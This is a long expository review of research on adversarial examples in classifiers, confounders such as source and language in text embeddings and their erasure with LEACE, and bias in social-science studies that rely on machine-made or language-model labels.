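The gene classifiers apparently failed because they had learned a real pattern. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this is common in image recognition. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see. Some of these patterns work well on new photographs, but a tiny change to the pixels can make them point to the wrong label.

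In this theory, a feature is a number *f*(*x*) computed from an input *x* and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each input.

For example, suppose half of all reviews say "picture" and 70% of those are positive, while the other half say "film" and 30% of those are positive. Let *f* be +1 for "picture" and −1 for "film". The average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is 0.4, so the feature is useful. An attacker who can swap the two words can lower the average to −1 by putting "film" in every positive review and "picture" in every negative one. The feature is therefore not robust, and collecting more reviews would not change that.

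To test whether real classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly until a classifier gave each one a chosen wrong label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. To a person, this training set would look like dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". The new classifier still had good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It must have learned from the faint patterns the alterations added, so those patterns also occur in real photographs and help predict the right label.

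In another experiment, the team rebuilt the training photographs so that they contained mainly the features that an attack-resistant classifier used. Ordinary training on these photographs produced a classifier that was also fairly resistant. When the team instead rebuilt the photographs using an ordinary classifier's features, the new classifier had good accuracy but almost no resistance. This is good evidence that the training data, as well as the training method, affects how easily an attacker can mislead a classifier.

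The theory can also explain why an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another, since both may have learned the same pattern. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that it would be odd for separately developed programs to have the same bug by accident. But Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to explain every adversarial input, and they mention that another researcher has constructed some that don't exploit useful features.

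The theory needs a slight change for text, because people can see the word "picture" but don't use it to judge whether a review is favourable. The cues in SNLI fit this description, as does the link between sentence structure and subject area that Shaib and colleagues trained into language models.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with deliberately wrong labels on reviews. They would swap words in each review until a classifier mistook negative for positive or positive for negative, and train a new classifier on the mistaken labels. But word swaps often change the meaning, so some of the "wrong" labels would be right. Unless people first removed the swaps that changed the correct label, the new classifier could do well on ordinary reviews without having learned any hidden pattern.

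### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, link errors on crafted inputs to ordinary errors without examining what a classifier has learned. They start with an image that the classifier labels correctly and add random noise to every pixel. They argue that if the classifier mislabels even a small share of the noisy copies, it must also mislabel some image very close to the original.

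The argument is exact for a linear classifier, where a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and μ the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the original to the nearest error is

*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

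A typical noisy copy of an image is much further from the original than the nearest error is. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and adding noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 to each of them moves the image a distance of about σ√3072, or 5.5. Random noise spreads over 3,072 directions, and only the part that points towards the classifier's boundary brings the image closer to an error. An attacker can move the image in that direction alone, so a change less than a twentieth as large is enough to cause an error.

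Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distance to the nearest known error fairly well for several image classifiers, even though neural networks do not have flat boundaries. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for a classifier that another team had trained to resist attacks, whose errors were further away than predicted.

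They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within the distance *d* of an error. The theorem covers distances from the noisy copies, not from the original photograph, but it shows that small harmful changes can exist even when nothing is unusual about the network. If this explanation is right, crafted and ordinary errors belong to the same set, and the attacker just has a better way of finding them.

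The argument carries over poorly to text. An attacker can change a pixel value by a thousandth, but there is no word a thousandth of the way from "film" to "picture". The nearest error in a network's embedding space may lie between words, at a point that matches no actual text. Text also has no standard equivalent of random noise, and we may learn little about the effect of synonyms from an error rate under random typos. Ford and colleagues also assume that every noisy copy keeps its correct label, which is reasonable for faint noise in a photograph but false for random changes to words.

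Counting gives a cruder version of the argument for text. A 20-word review has about 600,000 variants that differ from it by one word. If only one in 100,000 of them causes an error, about six still do, and a program that tries every swap will find them. If the attacker may use only five synonyms for each word, there are just 100 variants. Unless synonyms cause errors more often than other words, the chance that at least one of them causes an error is about one in 1,000. This may partly explain why attacks succeed much less often when researchers allow only close synonyms.

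### Edits traced through language models

These theories don't address whether crafted and ordinary changes to a text have the same effect inside a model. Chan, Liu and colleagues examined this in *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), using four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens.

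They also used a version of HotFlip that chose tokens to make the text as hard as possible for the model to predict. For each change HotFlip made, they prepared a control text with a random token at the same position. Any difference between the two texts must come from the choice of token, not from the number or position of the edits.

The table shows two measures for the smallest GPT-2 model. The first, loss, is the logarithm of perplexity and was 3.92 for the unaltered passages. The second compares the model's continuations of the original and altered passages, and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

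| Change | Loss, 5% changed | Loss, 30% changed | Continuation, 5% changed | Continuation, 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
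| HotFlip | 5.38 | 11.03 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Random tokens at HotFlip's positions | 4.81 | 8.52 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

HotFlip had a larger effect than its control on both measures for all six models at both rates. The comparison between typos and HotFlip is less informative because the typos altered far more of the text. Changing 5% of the characters affects about 23% of five-letter words. A high loss is also not necessarily a mistake, since a good model should assign a low probability to a random word.

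Chan and colleagues also compared the model's embeddings at each layer. With 30% of the tokens changed, HotFlip moved GPT-2's embeddings further from those of the original text than the random control did. It also caused a larger increase in their intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. By these measures, HotFlip's edits act like a stronger form of random token replacement.

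Higher rates of typos lowered the intrinsic dimension in the early layers, whereas random tokens raised it. This is some evidence that misleading changes do not all have the same internal effect. However, typos also change how the tokenizer splits the text, which makes the altered text's embeddings harder to compare with those of the original.

One internal effect did appear with all six kinds of change. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. Heads that help the model continue repeated sequences tended to spread their attention more widely after a change, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. Chan and colleagues did not report this measure for HotFlip, so it is unclear whether a deliberate attack has the same effect.

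Crafted and ordinary errors may therefore share some internal effects, but the study does not establish this. A program generated the typos and synonyms, and the study measured next-token predictions instead of classification errors. A more direct test would compare the embeddings of crafted and naturally occurring reviews that fooled a sentiment classifier with those of similar reviews that it labelled correctly.

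### Real patterns and artefacts

Ilyas and colleagues showed that patterns invisible to people can predict the right label. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a useful pattern may still be an artefact, something the method of observation introduced. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the light source, but it is partly a product of the lens. A pattern may also be real even if people can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

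Buckner recommends finding out how a pattern arises. Engineers noticed checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images, traced them to one processing step, and could then reduce them. The protein classifiers' dependence on row order is an artefact that researchers could trace in the same way. The codon preferences, by contrast, exist independently of any classifier.

He also suggests analysing the same data with methods that differ as much as possible, because a pattern they all find is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. When Kuleshov and colleagues altered Yelp reviews to fool one classifier, three others still labelled 78% to 91% of them correctly, so many of the changes exploited something specific to the target. If the changes had fooled all four classifiers, the result would have shown less, because all four learned from the same reviews and could share a correlation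 that exists only there. The training method may also matter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are really useful, and notes that they came from models trained on labelled images.

Buckner also proposes changing the pattern to see what else changes. He used to cycle through a forest where flickering sunlight gave him migraine auras, which disturb vision. He had them nowhere else at the time, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest. But preventing the aura with medication would not have changed the forest. Similarly, researchers could replace "film" with "picture" in many reviews and ask readers whether the writer's opinion had changed. If readers say no, the word is not a reason for the label, even if it predicts the label well.

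The correlation may still be real. Buckner points out that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. A film director, for example, may add lens flares deliberately. Admirers' preference for the word "picture" is useful to someone studying how critics write, but it is a source of error for someone measuring what critics think.

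## Measurements of what text embeddings encode

A critic's habit of writing "picture" instead of "film" affects a review's embedding as well as its label. Many researchers use embeddings without training a classifier, to cluster texts, find the text most similar to a given one, or identify the main topics in a large collection. A misleading attribute then places texts close together or far apart for the wrong reason, and this is harder to notice than a classifier's mistake because there is no predicted label to check.

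### Tweets and bills

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, imagine a political scientist who studies American politics using senators' tweets and summaries of bills in Congress. They sorted the embeddings of 5,000 tweets and 5,000 bill summaries into 25 clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each text to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its texts. Some clusters consisted mostly of tweets and others mostly of bill summaries, so someone looking for texts about immigration would find the tweets and the bill summaries in different clusters. The source of the text is a confounder, like genre in the film scholar's study.

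This example is only an illustration, since nobody had labelled these texts by subject. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026), a later study with two of the same authors, measured how clearly the source shows in the embeddings. A linear classifier could tell the tweets from the bill summaries almost perfectly.

The way developers train embedding models may explain this. A model trained on pairs of related texts learns to place the two texts in each pair close together and far from the other texts in the same batch. Fan and colleagues point out that a batch often comes from a single source. The model then rarely has to learn that a tweet and a bill concern the same subject, so texts from different sources can end up in different regions of the embedding space.

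### The terms of a similarity score

Fan and colleagues describe the embedding of a text as a sum:

*X* = *B_z Z* + *B_c C* + *B_u U* + noise.

*Z* is the content the researcher cares about, *C* is an observed confounder such as source or language, and *U* represents unobserved confounders. The matrices *B_z*, *B_c* and *B_u* determine how each affects the embedding.

The similarity of two texts is the dot product of their embeddings. If the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice the dot product, so distances depend on it too. Multiplying out the sums for texts 0 and 1 gives

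*x*₀ · *x*₁ = *z*₀ᵀ Γ_zz *z*₁ + *c*₀ᵀ Γ_cc *c*₁ + *z*₀ᵀ Γ_zc *c*₁ + *c*₀ᵀ Γ_cz *z*₁ + terms with *u* and noise,

where Γ_jk = *B_j*ᵀ *B_k*. Only the first term compares the contents of the two texts. The second raises the similarity of texts from the same source. The third and fourth compare the content of one text with the source of the other, and they are zero only if content and source affect the embedding in perpendicular directions.

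Suppose *z* is +1 for immigration and −1 for taxes, *c* is +1 for tweets and −1 for bills, Γ_zz is 0.2, Γ_cc is 0.3, and all the other terms are zero. An immigration tweet and an immigration bill have a similarity of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. An immigration tweet and a tax tweet have a similarity of −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1. A search for texts similar to the immigration tweet would therefore rank the tax tweet above the immigration bill.

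### Erasing a known confounder

If the source of each text is known, researchers can remove much of its effect with a method called LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. It looks for the matrix *P* that changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing their covariance with the confounder:

minimise E‖*PX* − *X*‖², subject to Cov(*PX*, *C*) = 0.

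With two sources, the constraint means that tweets and bill summaries have the same average adjusted embedding. No linear classifier can then achieve a lower loss on these texts than one that ignores the embedding. The problem has an exact solution that depends only on the covariances of the embeddings with each other and with *C*. It removes one of several hundred directions for two sources, and at most two for three. The same *P* applies to every text, so the researcher can adjust texts added later without knowing their source.

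In the example above, erasure removes the source term. The immigration tweet then has a similarity of 0.2 to the immigration bill and −0.2 to the tax tweet, so the search correctly ranks the bill higher.

Fan and colleagues tested LEACE on ten embedding models. To test clustering, they combined bill summaries, executive orders and newspaper articles that experts had sorted into 21 subjects, and measured "purity", the share of texts that belong to the most common subject in their cluster. To test search, they used pairs of texts about the same event or court case, and measured Recall@1, the share of texts whose nearest neighbour is the other text in the pair. The table shows some of the results.

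| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering bills and newspapers (purity) | MiniLM | 0.346 | 0.507 |
| Clustering orders and newspapers (purity) | E5-small | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| German–Italian court summaries (Recall@1) | E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| French–Italian court summaries (Recall@1) | E5-large | 0.831 | 0.983 |
| German–Italian court summaries (Recall@1) | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |
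| LexisNexis and Wikipedia case summaries (Recall@1) | E5-large | 0.209 | 0.381 |

Erasure improved clustering for every model and every combination of sources, though sometimes only slightly. Even afterward, about half of the bills and newspaper articles that MiniLM embedded were in a cluster where another subject was more common, so source was only one cause of the poor clusters.

The largest gain was in searching Swiss court summaries across languages. With E5-large, a multilingual model, erasing the language signal raised Recall@1, the share of German and Italian summaries whose closest text was their own counterpart, from 0.18 to 0.83. The model evidently already had the information to match them. MiniLM, which was built for English, still found almost none of the counterparts after erasure, since erasure can't supply information that a model never learned.

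Fan and colleagues also measured the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. For German and French summaries, this component separated the two languages almost exactly. Across their search tests, erasure helped more when the component accounted for more of the variation (a correlation of 0.79). Deleting the component sometimes worked as well as LEACE, but in some cases it made search worse than leaving the embeddings unchanged, and it badly damaged performance on other collections.

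In these tests, LEACE learned its adjustment from the same texts that the researchers then searched or clustered. Kiepura and colleagues found similar gains when they used separate texts for evaluation. With E5-small, a smaller multilingual model, Recall@1 between German and Italian rose from 0.054 to 0.649.

### Content that correlates with the source

LEACE removes only the confounders that the researcher names, so the terms with *U* remain, and Fan and colleagues say it is unclear whether erasure increases or reduces that bias. Detailed labels can also be useless if each one covers very few texts. When they tried to erase the source from English news articles from dozens of outlets, search did not improve. They also mention earlier work in which erasing language from a search system gave mixed results, perhaps because short queries behave differently from whole documents.

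Erasure can also distort content when content and source are related. Suppose 80% of the tweets and 20% of the bills are about immigration, and the rest are about taxes. The average tweet then differs from the average bill partly because of subject. To make the averages equal, LEACE has to remove some of that difference in subject too.

In the simplest case, with equally many tweets and bills and no noise, the adjusted value for subject is *z* − 0.6*c*. An immigration tweet gets 0.4, an immigration bill 1.6 and a tax bill −0.4. The two immigration texts differ by 1.2 because one is a tweet, which leaves the tweet closer to the tax bill, at a distance of 0.8. The dot product would still rank the immigration bill as more similar to the tweet, so the amount of harm depends on the measure of similarity.

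The tests could hardly have revealed this problem. Most documents in the court collections come in matched sets, so the contents are similar in each language or source. For the 21 subjects, Kiepura and colleagues rebuilt the collection with at most 64 texts per subject from each source, which keeps the mix of subjects nearly equal. Someone who combines senators' tweets with bills can't assume that the mix is similar. Kiepura and colleagues note that they did not investigate the effect of correlations between source and subject. Before relying on adjusted embeddings, a researcher could label a few hundred texts by subject and check whether the sources differ much.

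### Erasure without labels

Researchers often don't have the labels that LEACE needs. Records of where the texts came from may be lost, or the attribute may be hard to observe. Kiepura and colleagues cite a finding by Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) that neural search programs favour machine-written texts over comparable human ones. Erasing that preference would require knowing which texts a machine wrote, and the detectors that could supply these labels make errors.

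Kiepura and colleagues therefore tried to find the confounder from the embeddings alone. In their simplest LEACE-based method, they ran k-means and used the resulting clusters in place of the missing labels. They set the number of clusters automatically, based on how well separated the clusters were, without using the actual number of languages or sources.

The table compares this method with LEACE using the true labels. The first three columns of figures show how well a linear classifier can still recover the language or source from the embeddings, measured by AUC. This is the probability that the classifier scores a text from the right group higher than one from another group, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last three columns show Recall@10, the share of texts whose counterpart is among their ten nearest neighbors.

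| Collection and model | AUC, unadjusted | AUC, clusters | AUC, true labels | Recall, unadjusted | Recall, clusters | Recall, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court, three languages, E5-small | 0.999 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.492 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| US Supreme Court, three sources, E5-small | 0.999 | 0.699 | 0.615 | 0.626 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| US Supreme Court, three sources, MiniLM | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.611 | 0.697 | 0.715 | 0.749 |

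On the Swiss summaries, the clusters matched the three languages so well that the two methods gave the same results. On the Supreme Court summaries, which came from Oyez, LexisNexis and Wikipedia, clustering separated the sources fairly well with E5-small but mostly failed to with MiniLM.

With texts from only Oyez and LexisNexis, k-means produced the correct number of clusters, two, for both E5-small and MiniLM. E5-small's clusters largely matched the texts' sources, but MiniLM's were almost unrelated to them. In a comparison of ten models on the same two sources, clustering separated the sources with the three E5 models but with none of the other seven.

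This failure may matter less than it seems. K-means groups texts by whatever differences dominate the distances between them, so it is most likely to find a confounder that distorts those distances badly. Where it missed the source, erasing the source would have helped less. Even with the true labels, erasure raised MiniLM's Recall@10 on the three sources by only about 5 points, compared with 17 for E5-small. The greater danger is that the clusters follow the subject, because LEACE would then erase part of what the researcher wants to study. Without labels, the researcher can tell whether the clusters follow a confounder or the subject only by reading texts from each cluster.

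Deleting the first principal component also needs no labels, but one direction is too few for three languages. The averages of three groups generally form a triangle, so making them equal requires removing both of the triangle's dimensions. On the Swiss summaries, deleting one component gave a Recall@10 of 0.897, and deleting two gave 0.968. On the Supreme Court summaries, deleting more components never removed nearly as much of the source as LEACE did with the true labels.

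### What a linear classifier misses

After LEACE was applied with the true labels, a linear classifier predicting the language of the Swiss summaries had an AUC of only 0.577. A small neural network reached 0.923 on the same adjusted embeddings. The embeddings therefore still encoded the language, but in a form that the linear classifier could not use.

LEACE makes the groups' average embeddings equal, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose that, after erasure, one number in the embedding is +1 for half of the German texts, −1 for the other half, and 0 for every Italian text. Both groups average zero. A classifier that scores texts by this number, or by its negative, ranks a German text above an Italian one half the time, which is an AUC of 0.5. A network that squares the number gets 1 for every German text and 0 for every Italian text, so it can separate them perfectly.

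The linear figure is also not exactly 0.5, because LEACE removes the covariance only in the texts it learns from, and new texts differ slightly from those.

The remaining information did little harm to the search, which found 97% of the counterparts among the ten nearest texts. A more elaborate method, which removed 32 directions, left less information for the neural network to use on the Swiss summaries (an AUC of 0.838), but the search then found only 92% of the counterparts. On the collection with 21 subjects, the same method hid the source better than clustering did but produced less pure clusters (0.263 compared with 0.320). Hiding the source better does not necessarily improve comparisons of content, so a study that measures only how well the source is hidden cannot show that the comparisons improved.

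Whether the leftover information matters depends on how the adjusted embeddings are used. A neural network that takes them as input will probably still be able to identify the language.

### Embeddings as control variables

Economists and political scientists also use embeddings to estimate causal effects, such as whether positive wording in reviews raises sales. If books sell better than films and also get more positive reviews, someone making a simple comparison would mistake the effect of the product type for an effect of the wording. Researchers usually avoid this by comparing positive and negative reviews of similar products. If nobody recorded the product type, the review's embedding seems a convenient substitute.

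*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows how controlling for product type by comparing reviews with similar embeddings can fail. The embedding contains the product type, but also the positive or negative wording whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Reviews with nearly the same embedding will therefore be almost all positive or almost all negative, leaving too few of the other kind for a comparison.

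They derive a limit on how many useful comparisons remain. Let *e* be the probability that a text with a given embedding is positive, and let *R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve in predicting the wording from the embedding. Then

share of texts with α ≤ *e* ≤ 1 − α is at most *R*/α.

Even the best classifier is wrong at least a fraction α of the time on texts whose *e* is between α and 1 − α. If it is wrong on 1% of all texts, at most 10% of texts can have an *e* between 0.1 and 0.9. An embedding is therefore less suitable as a control in a study of sentiment the more accurately a classifier can predict sentiment from it.

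Neubrander and colleagues simulated documents in which the true effect was 0.5. A comparison without controls overestimated it by 0.110. Controlling for the proportions of topics in each document, computed from the full text, reduced the error to between 0.019 and 0.090, depending on the estimation method. When they deleted the words that defined the treatment before computing the controls, the error fell to about 0.009.

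They also tried using LEACE to erase the treatment from the topic proportions. The error went back up to 0.110, the same as with no controls. LEACE makes the covariance between the controls and the treatment zero, and in a linear regression, controls that are uncorrelated with the treatment do not change its estimated effect. The product type is a confounder because it predicts the wording, so a method that erases everything related to the wording erases the product type too. LEACE helped Fan and colleagues compare documents, but it is the wrong method here.

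Hiding the sentiment words also worked well on Amazon reviews, but less completely. While training a version of DistilBERT, the researchers replaced each of these words with a neutral marker instead of deleting it, which preserved the word order and context. They then simulated whether readers made a purchase. Hiding the words reduced the error from 0.151 to 0.029 with weak confounding, and from 0.235 to 0.100 with strong confounding. The test favoured the method, because the researchers had derived the simulated confounders from text with the sentiment words already hidden. In real reviews, the sentiment words themselves may carry information about the product, as when "delicious" suggests food.

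In a final application, they asked whether hedged wording in 8,000 complaints about financial companies affected how often customers got a timely response. The simple comparison gave a drop of 3.3 percentage points, and the adjusted estimate was a drop of 0.6 points. They concluded that hedging has no effect, but the 95% interval for the adjusted estimate runs from a drop of 3.5 points to a rise of 2.3, so it doesn't rule out a 3.3-point drop.

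*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes other ways to keep the treatment from dominating the controls, including dropping the first principal component of the embeddings. But that component could reflect a confounder instead of the treatment. In the Swiss court summaries, it reflected the language, so if language were the confounder, dropping the component would remove the main control for it.

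The overlap problem is less direct when the treatment is not part of the text, as when doctors choose a drug after reading a patient's notes. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, works out what an embedding then controls for. He assumes that a document is a mixture of *K* topics with shares θ₁ to θ_K, that each word is an independent draw from this mixture, and that the document's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings. The expected embedding is then

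μ = θ₁*m*₁ + … + θ_K*m*_K,

where *m_k* is the average embedding of words from topic *k*. With suitable word embeddings, two different mixtures never give the same μ. Controlling for the embedding is therefore the same as controlling for the mixture of topics, and it is enough only if that mixture captures everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

That condition is hard to meet. "Signs of heart failure" and "no signs of heart failure" have almost the same mixture of topics, but a doctor would treat the two patients very differently. The model also doesn't separate a text's subject from its source. Hashtags and the stock phrases of bill summaries would count as topics, so documents with similar mixtures could form a cluster because they are all tweets.

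Freyaldenhoven avoided mixing texts from different sources in his own application by having a language model write a 500-word description of each of 363 US metropolitan areas. Clusters of these descriptions separated local employment trends more sharply than clusters based on industry and population data. However, the language model may have been trained on text about how employment had changed in each city, in which case the descriptions could contain some of the outcome they were supposed to help explain.

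### Images, careers and other data

Economists also use embeddings of product images and job histories. Some of these results apply to those embeddings too, because they are about lists of numbers, not language. The expansion of the dot product holds for any embedding that fits the sum, and LEACE would equalise the average embeddings of photographs from two cameras as it does for two languages. The limit on useful comparisons also applies to any embedding that predicts the treatment too well.

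Both studies of erasure tested it only on text, and only with language and source as confounders, so the measured improvements may not extend to other data or confounders. Kiepura and colleagues note that genre, writing style and author identity are still untested, even for text. The experiments with gene and protein classifiers counted misclassifications, so they don't show whether distances between gene or protein embeddings are misleading.

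Other results depend on features of text that images and careers may lack. A treatment is simple to hide when it consists of known words, but there is no fixed list of pixels to hide when the treatment is how expensive a product looks. Freyaldenhoven's proof does not account for word order, but order matters in careers, since moving from clerk to manager is different from moving from manager to clerk.

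## Replications and simulations of studies that use machine-made labels

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one forum is more hostile than another. The researcher collects 1,000 posts from each, has a classifier label them "hostile" or "not hostile", and compares the shares labeled hostile. The forums are equally hostile, with 200 hostile posts in each sample. The classifier correctly labels 80% of these in both forums, but its false positive rate is 5% in forum A and 15% in forum B, perhaps because friends in B often insult each other playfully.

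| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts caught | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Other posts marked hostile | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| Reported share of hostile posts | 20% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |

The reported difference of 8 points is highly statistically significant. If the classifier treated both forums alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 100,000. The finding is false, but readers could not tell this from the classifier's overall accuracy of 88%. The figure for forum A is correct partly by luck, because the classifier missed 40 hostile posts and wrongly flagged 40 others.

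### Random errors and errors tied to a group

If a share π of the posts is hostile, the classifier catches a share *s* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, the reported share is

*s*π + *f*(1 − π).

When *s* and *f* are the same in both forums, the reported difference is (*s* − *f*) times the real one. Since *s* − *f* is less than 1, these errors make the forums look more alike than they are. For example, if *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, real rates of 20% and 30% are reported as 24% and 31%.

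If a classifier's false positive rate differs between forums, its errors can make similar forums look different or reverse a real difference. Some detectors of AI writing had false positive rates that differed in this way between groups of writers. If 25% of the posts in forum A and 20% of those in forum B were hostile, the classifier in the example would label about 24% of A's posts and 28% of B's as hostile.

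Even random labelling errors can produce an apparent effect where none exists in a regression with two predictors. In a simple linear regression with one predictor, random errors can only hide a real effect. Researchers often assume that this is true of labelling errors in general, which would make any significant result safe. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call this assumption a widespread misconception in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*.

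For example, suppose 20% of the posts in forum A and 40% of those in forum B are hostile. Suppose also that hostile posts get ten more replies than other posts, and that the forum itself has no effect on replies. To hold hostility constant, a researcher compares only posts that the classifier labelled hostile. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 in both forums, 67% of these posts are really hostile in A and 84% in B. The posts from B therefore get about 1.8 more replies on average, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the forum affects the number of replies.

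### Four simulated studies

TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated studies in which they knew the true effects. Each study used a regression to estimate how an outcome changes with each of two predictors while the other stays the same. A classifier supplied either the outcome or one of the predictors, and its errors were either random or related to another variable in the regression.

| Variable the classifier supplied | Errors | Accuracy | Estimate from machine-made labels |
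|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | random | 72% | much too close to zero |
| Predictor | related to the outcome | 74% | wrong sign |
| Outcome | random | 72% | biased |
| Outcome | related to a predictor | 73% | severely biased |

The first result follows from arithmetic. Half of the simulated texts had the property. If a classifier is 72% accurate both on texts with the property and on texts without it, 72% of the texts it labels "yes" have the property, and so do 28% of those it labels "no". Comparing the two groups then recovers only 44% of the true difference in the outcome (0.72 − 0.28), even without a second predictor.

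A weak link between the errors and the outcome was enough to cause the reversal in the second row. The two predictors together explained 10% of the variation in the outcome, so the correlation between the true predictor and the outcome was at most about 0.32. Random errors at 74% accuracy would reduce that to about 0.15. The machine-made label also had a correlation of −0.17 with the part of the outcome that the predictors did not explain, which was enough to cancel the remaining 0.15. Social scientists often study effects this small, so a modest bias in the labels can reverse the sign of their results.

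Estimates from only the 100 to 400 hand-labeled texts were right on average in all four simulations, but they varied more from one simulated study to the next. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also tested four ways of combining hand labels with machine-made ones, and only their own method worked in all four simulations. For each text without a hand label, it weights both possible true labels by how likely each is, given the classifier's label. This requires a correct description of how the classifier's errors depend on the other variables, which a researcher may not have.

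The simulated classifiers were less accurate than most that researchers would use, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues also tried a real one. They labelled the 448,000 online comments in the CivilComments collection with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective agreed with the human labels on 92% of the comments, but marked comments as toxic too often when they involved race or ethnicity.

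The researchers then ran two regressions with each set of labels. The first predicted a comment's toxicity. With the machine-made labels, comments with more likes falsely appeared slightly less toxic, a relationship that was absent with the human labels. The second used toxicity and likes to predict whether a comment mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. Likes were directly related to these mentions when the researchers used the human labels, but the machine-made labels led them to miss this relationship.

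TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported a measure of the classifier's performance, 19% stated that the classifier mislabelled texts, and only one corrected for the errors.

### Repeating 2,361 comparisons with language models

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimated how often labelling errors change a conclusion in practice, which simulations do not show. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with data from 21 published social science studies. The tasks included recognising the stance of tweets and classifying sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing.

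The team formed 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. For some hypotheses, they grouped texts by information about them, such as whether the Conservatives or Labour had published a manifesto. For others, they used a keyword, such as whether a tweet contained "Trump". They then used a logistic regression to test whether a category was more common in one group than in the other. They ran each test once with human labels and again with labels from each of 18 language models, using five to seven versions of the instructions per task. This required 13 million machine-made labels and 1.4 million regressions.

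The machine-made labels could lead to four kinds of error:

- a false finding (type I error), where they show a significant difference and the human labels do not;
- a missed effect (type II error), where only the human labels show a significant difference;
- a reversed effect (type S error, for "sign"), where both show a significant difference but in opposite directions;
- a wrong size (type M error, for "magnitude"), where both agree on the direction but not on how large the difference is.

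The table gives the results for some of the models. False findings are a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, while missed and reversed effects are shares of the remaining hypotheses.

| Labels from | False findings | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
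| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Overall, Baumann and colleagues found that labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models for about half. One of their tables of advice gives 27% and 47%, which doesn't match the rest of the study. The smallest models' labels were hardly better than labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to a significant difference in the right direction, the size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

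The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses without a significant difference and one for those with a difference. It equals the share of wrong conclusions only if the two kinds of hypotheses are equally common. In a field where human labels would confirm one hypothesis in ten, GPT-4o's error rates would imply wrong conclusions for about 27% of hypotheses, and about four in five of its significant results would be wrong.

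### What the 31% includes

The study measures the effect of all labelling errors, along with the researcher's choice of model and instructions, and does not isolate texts that people read easily but that mislead a model. A vague category, an answer that matches none of the permitted labels, or a mistake in the human labels can also change a conclusion. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but could not do this for more than a dozen of the tasks, which had only one annotator per text.

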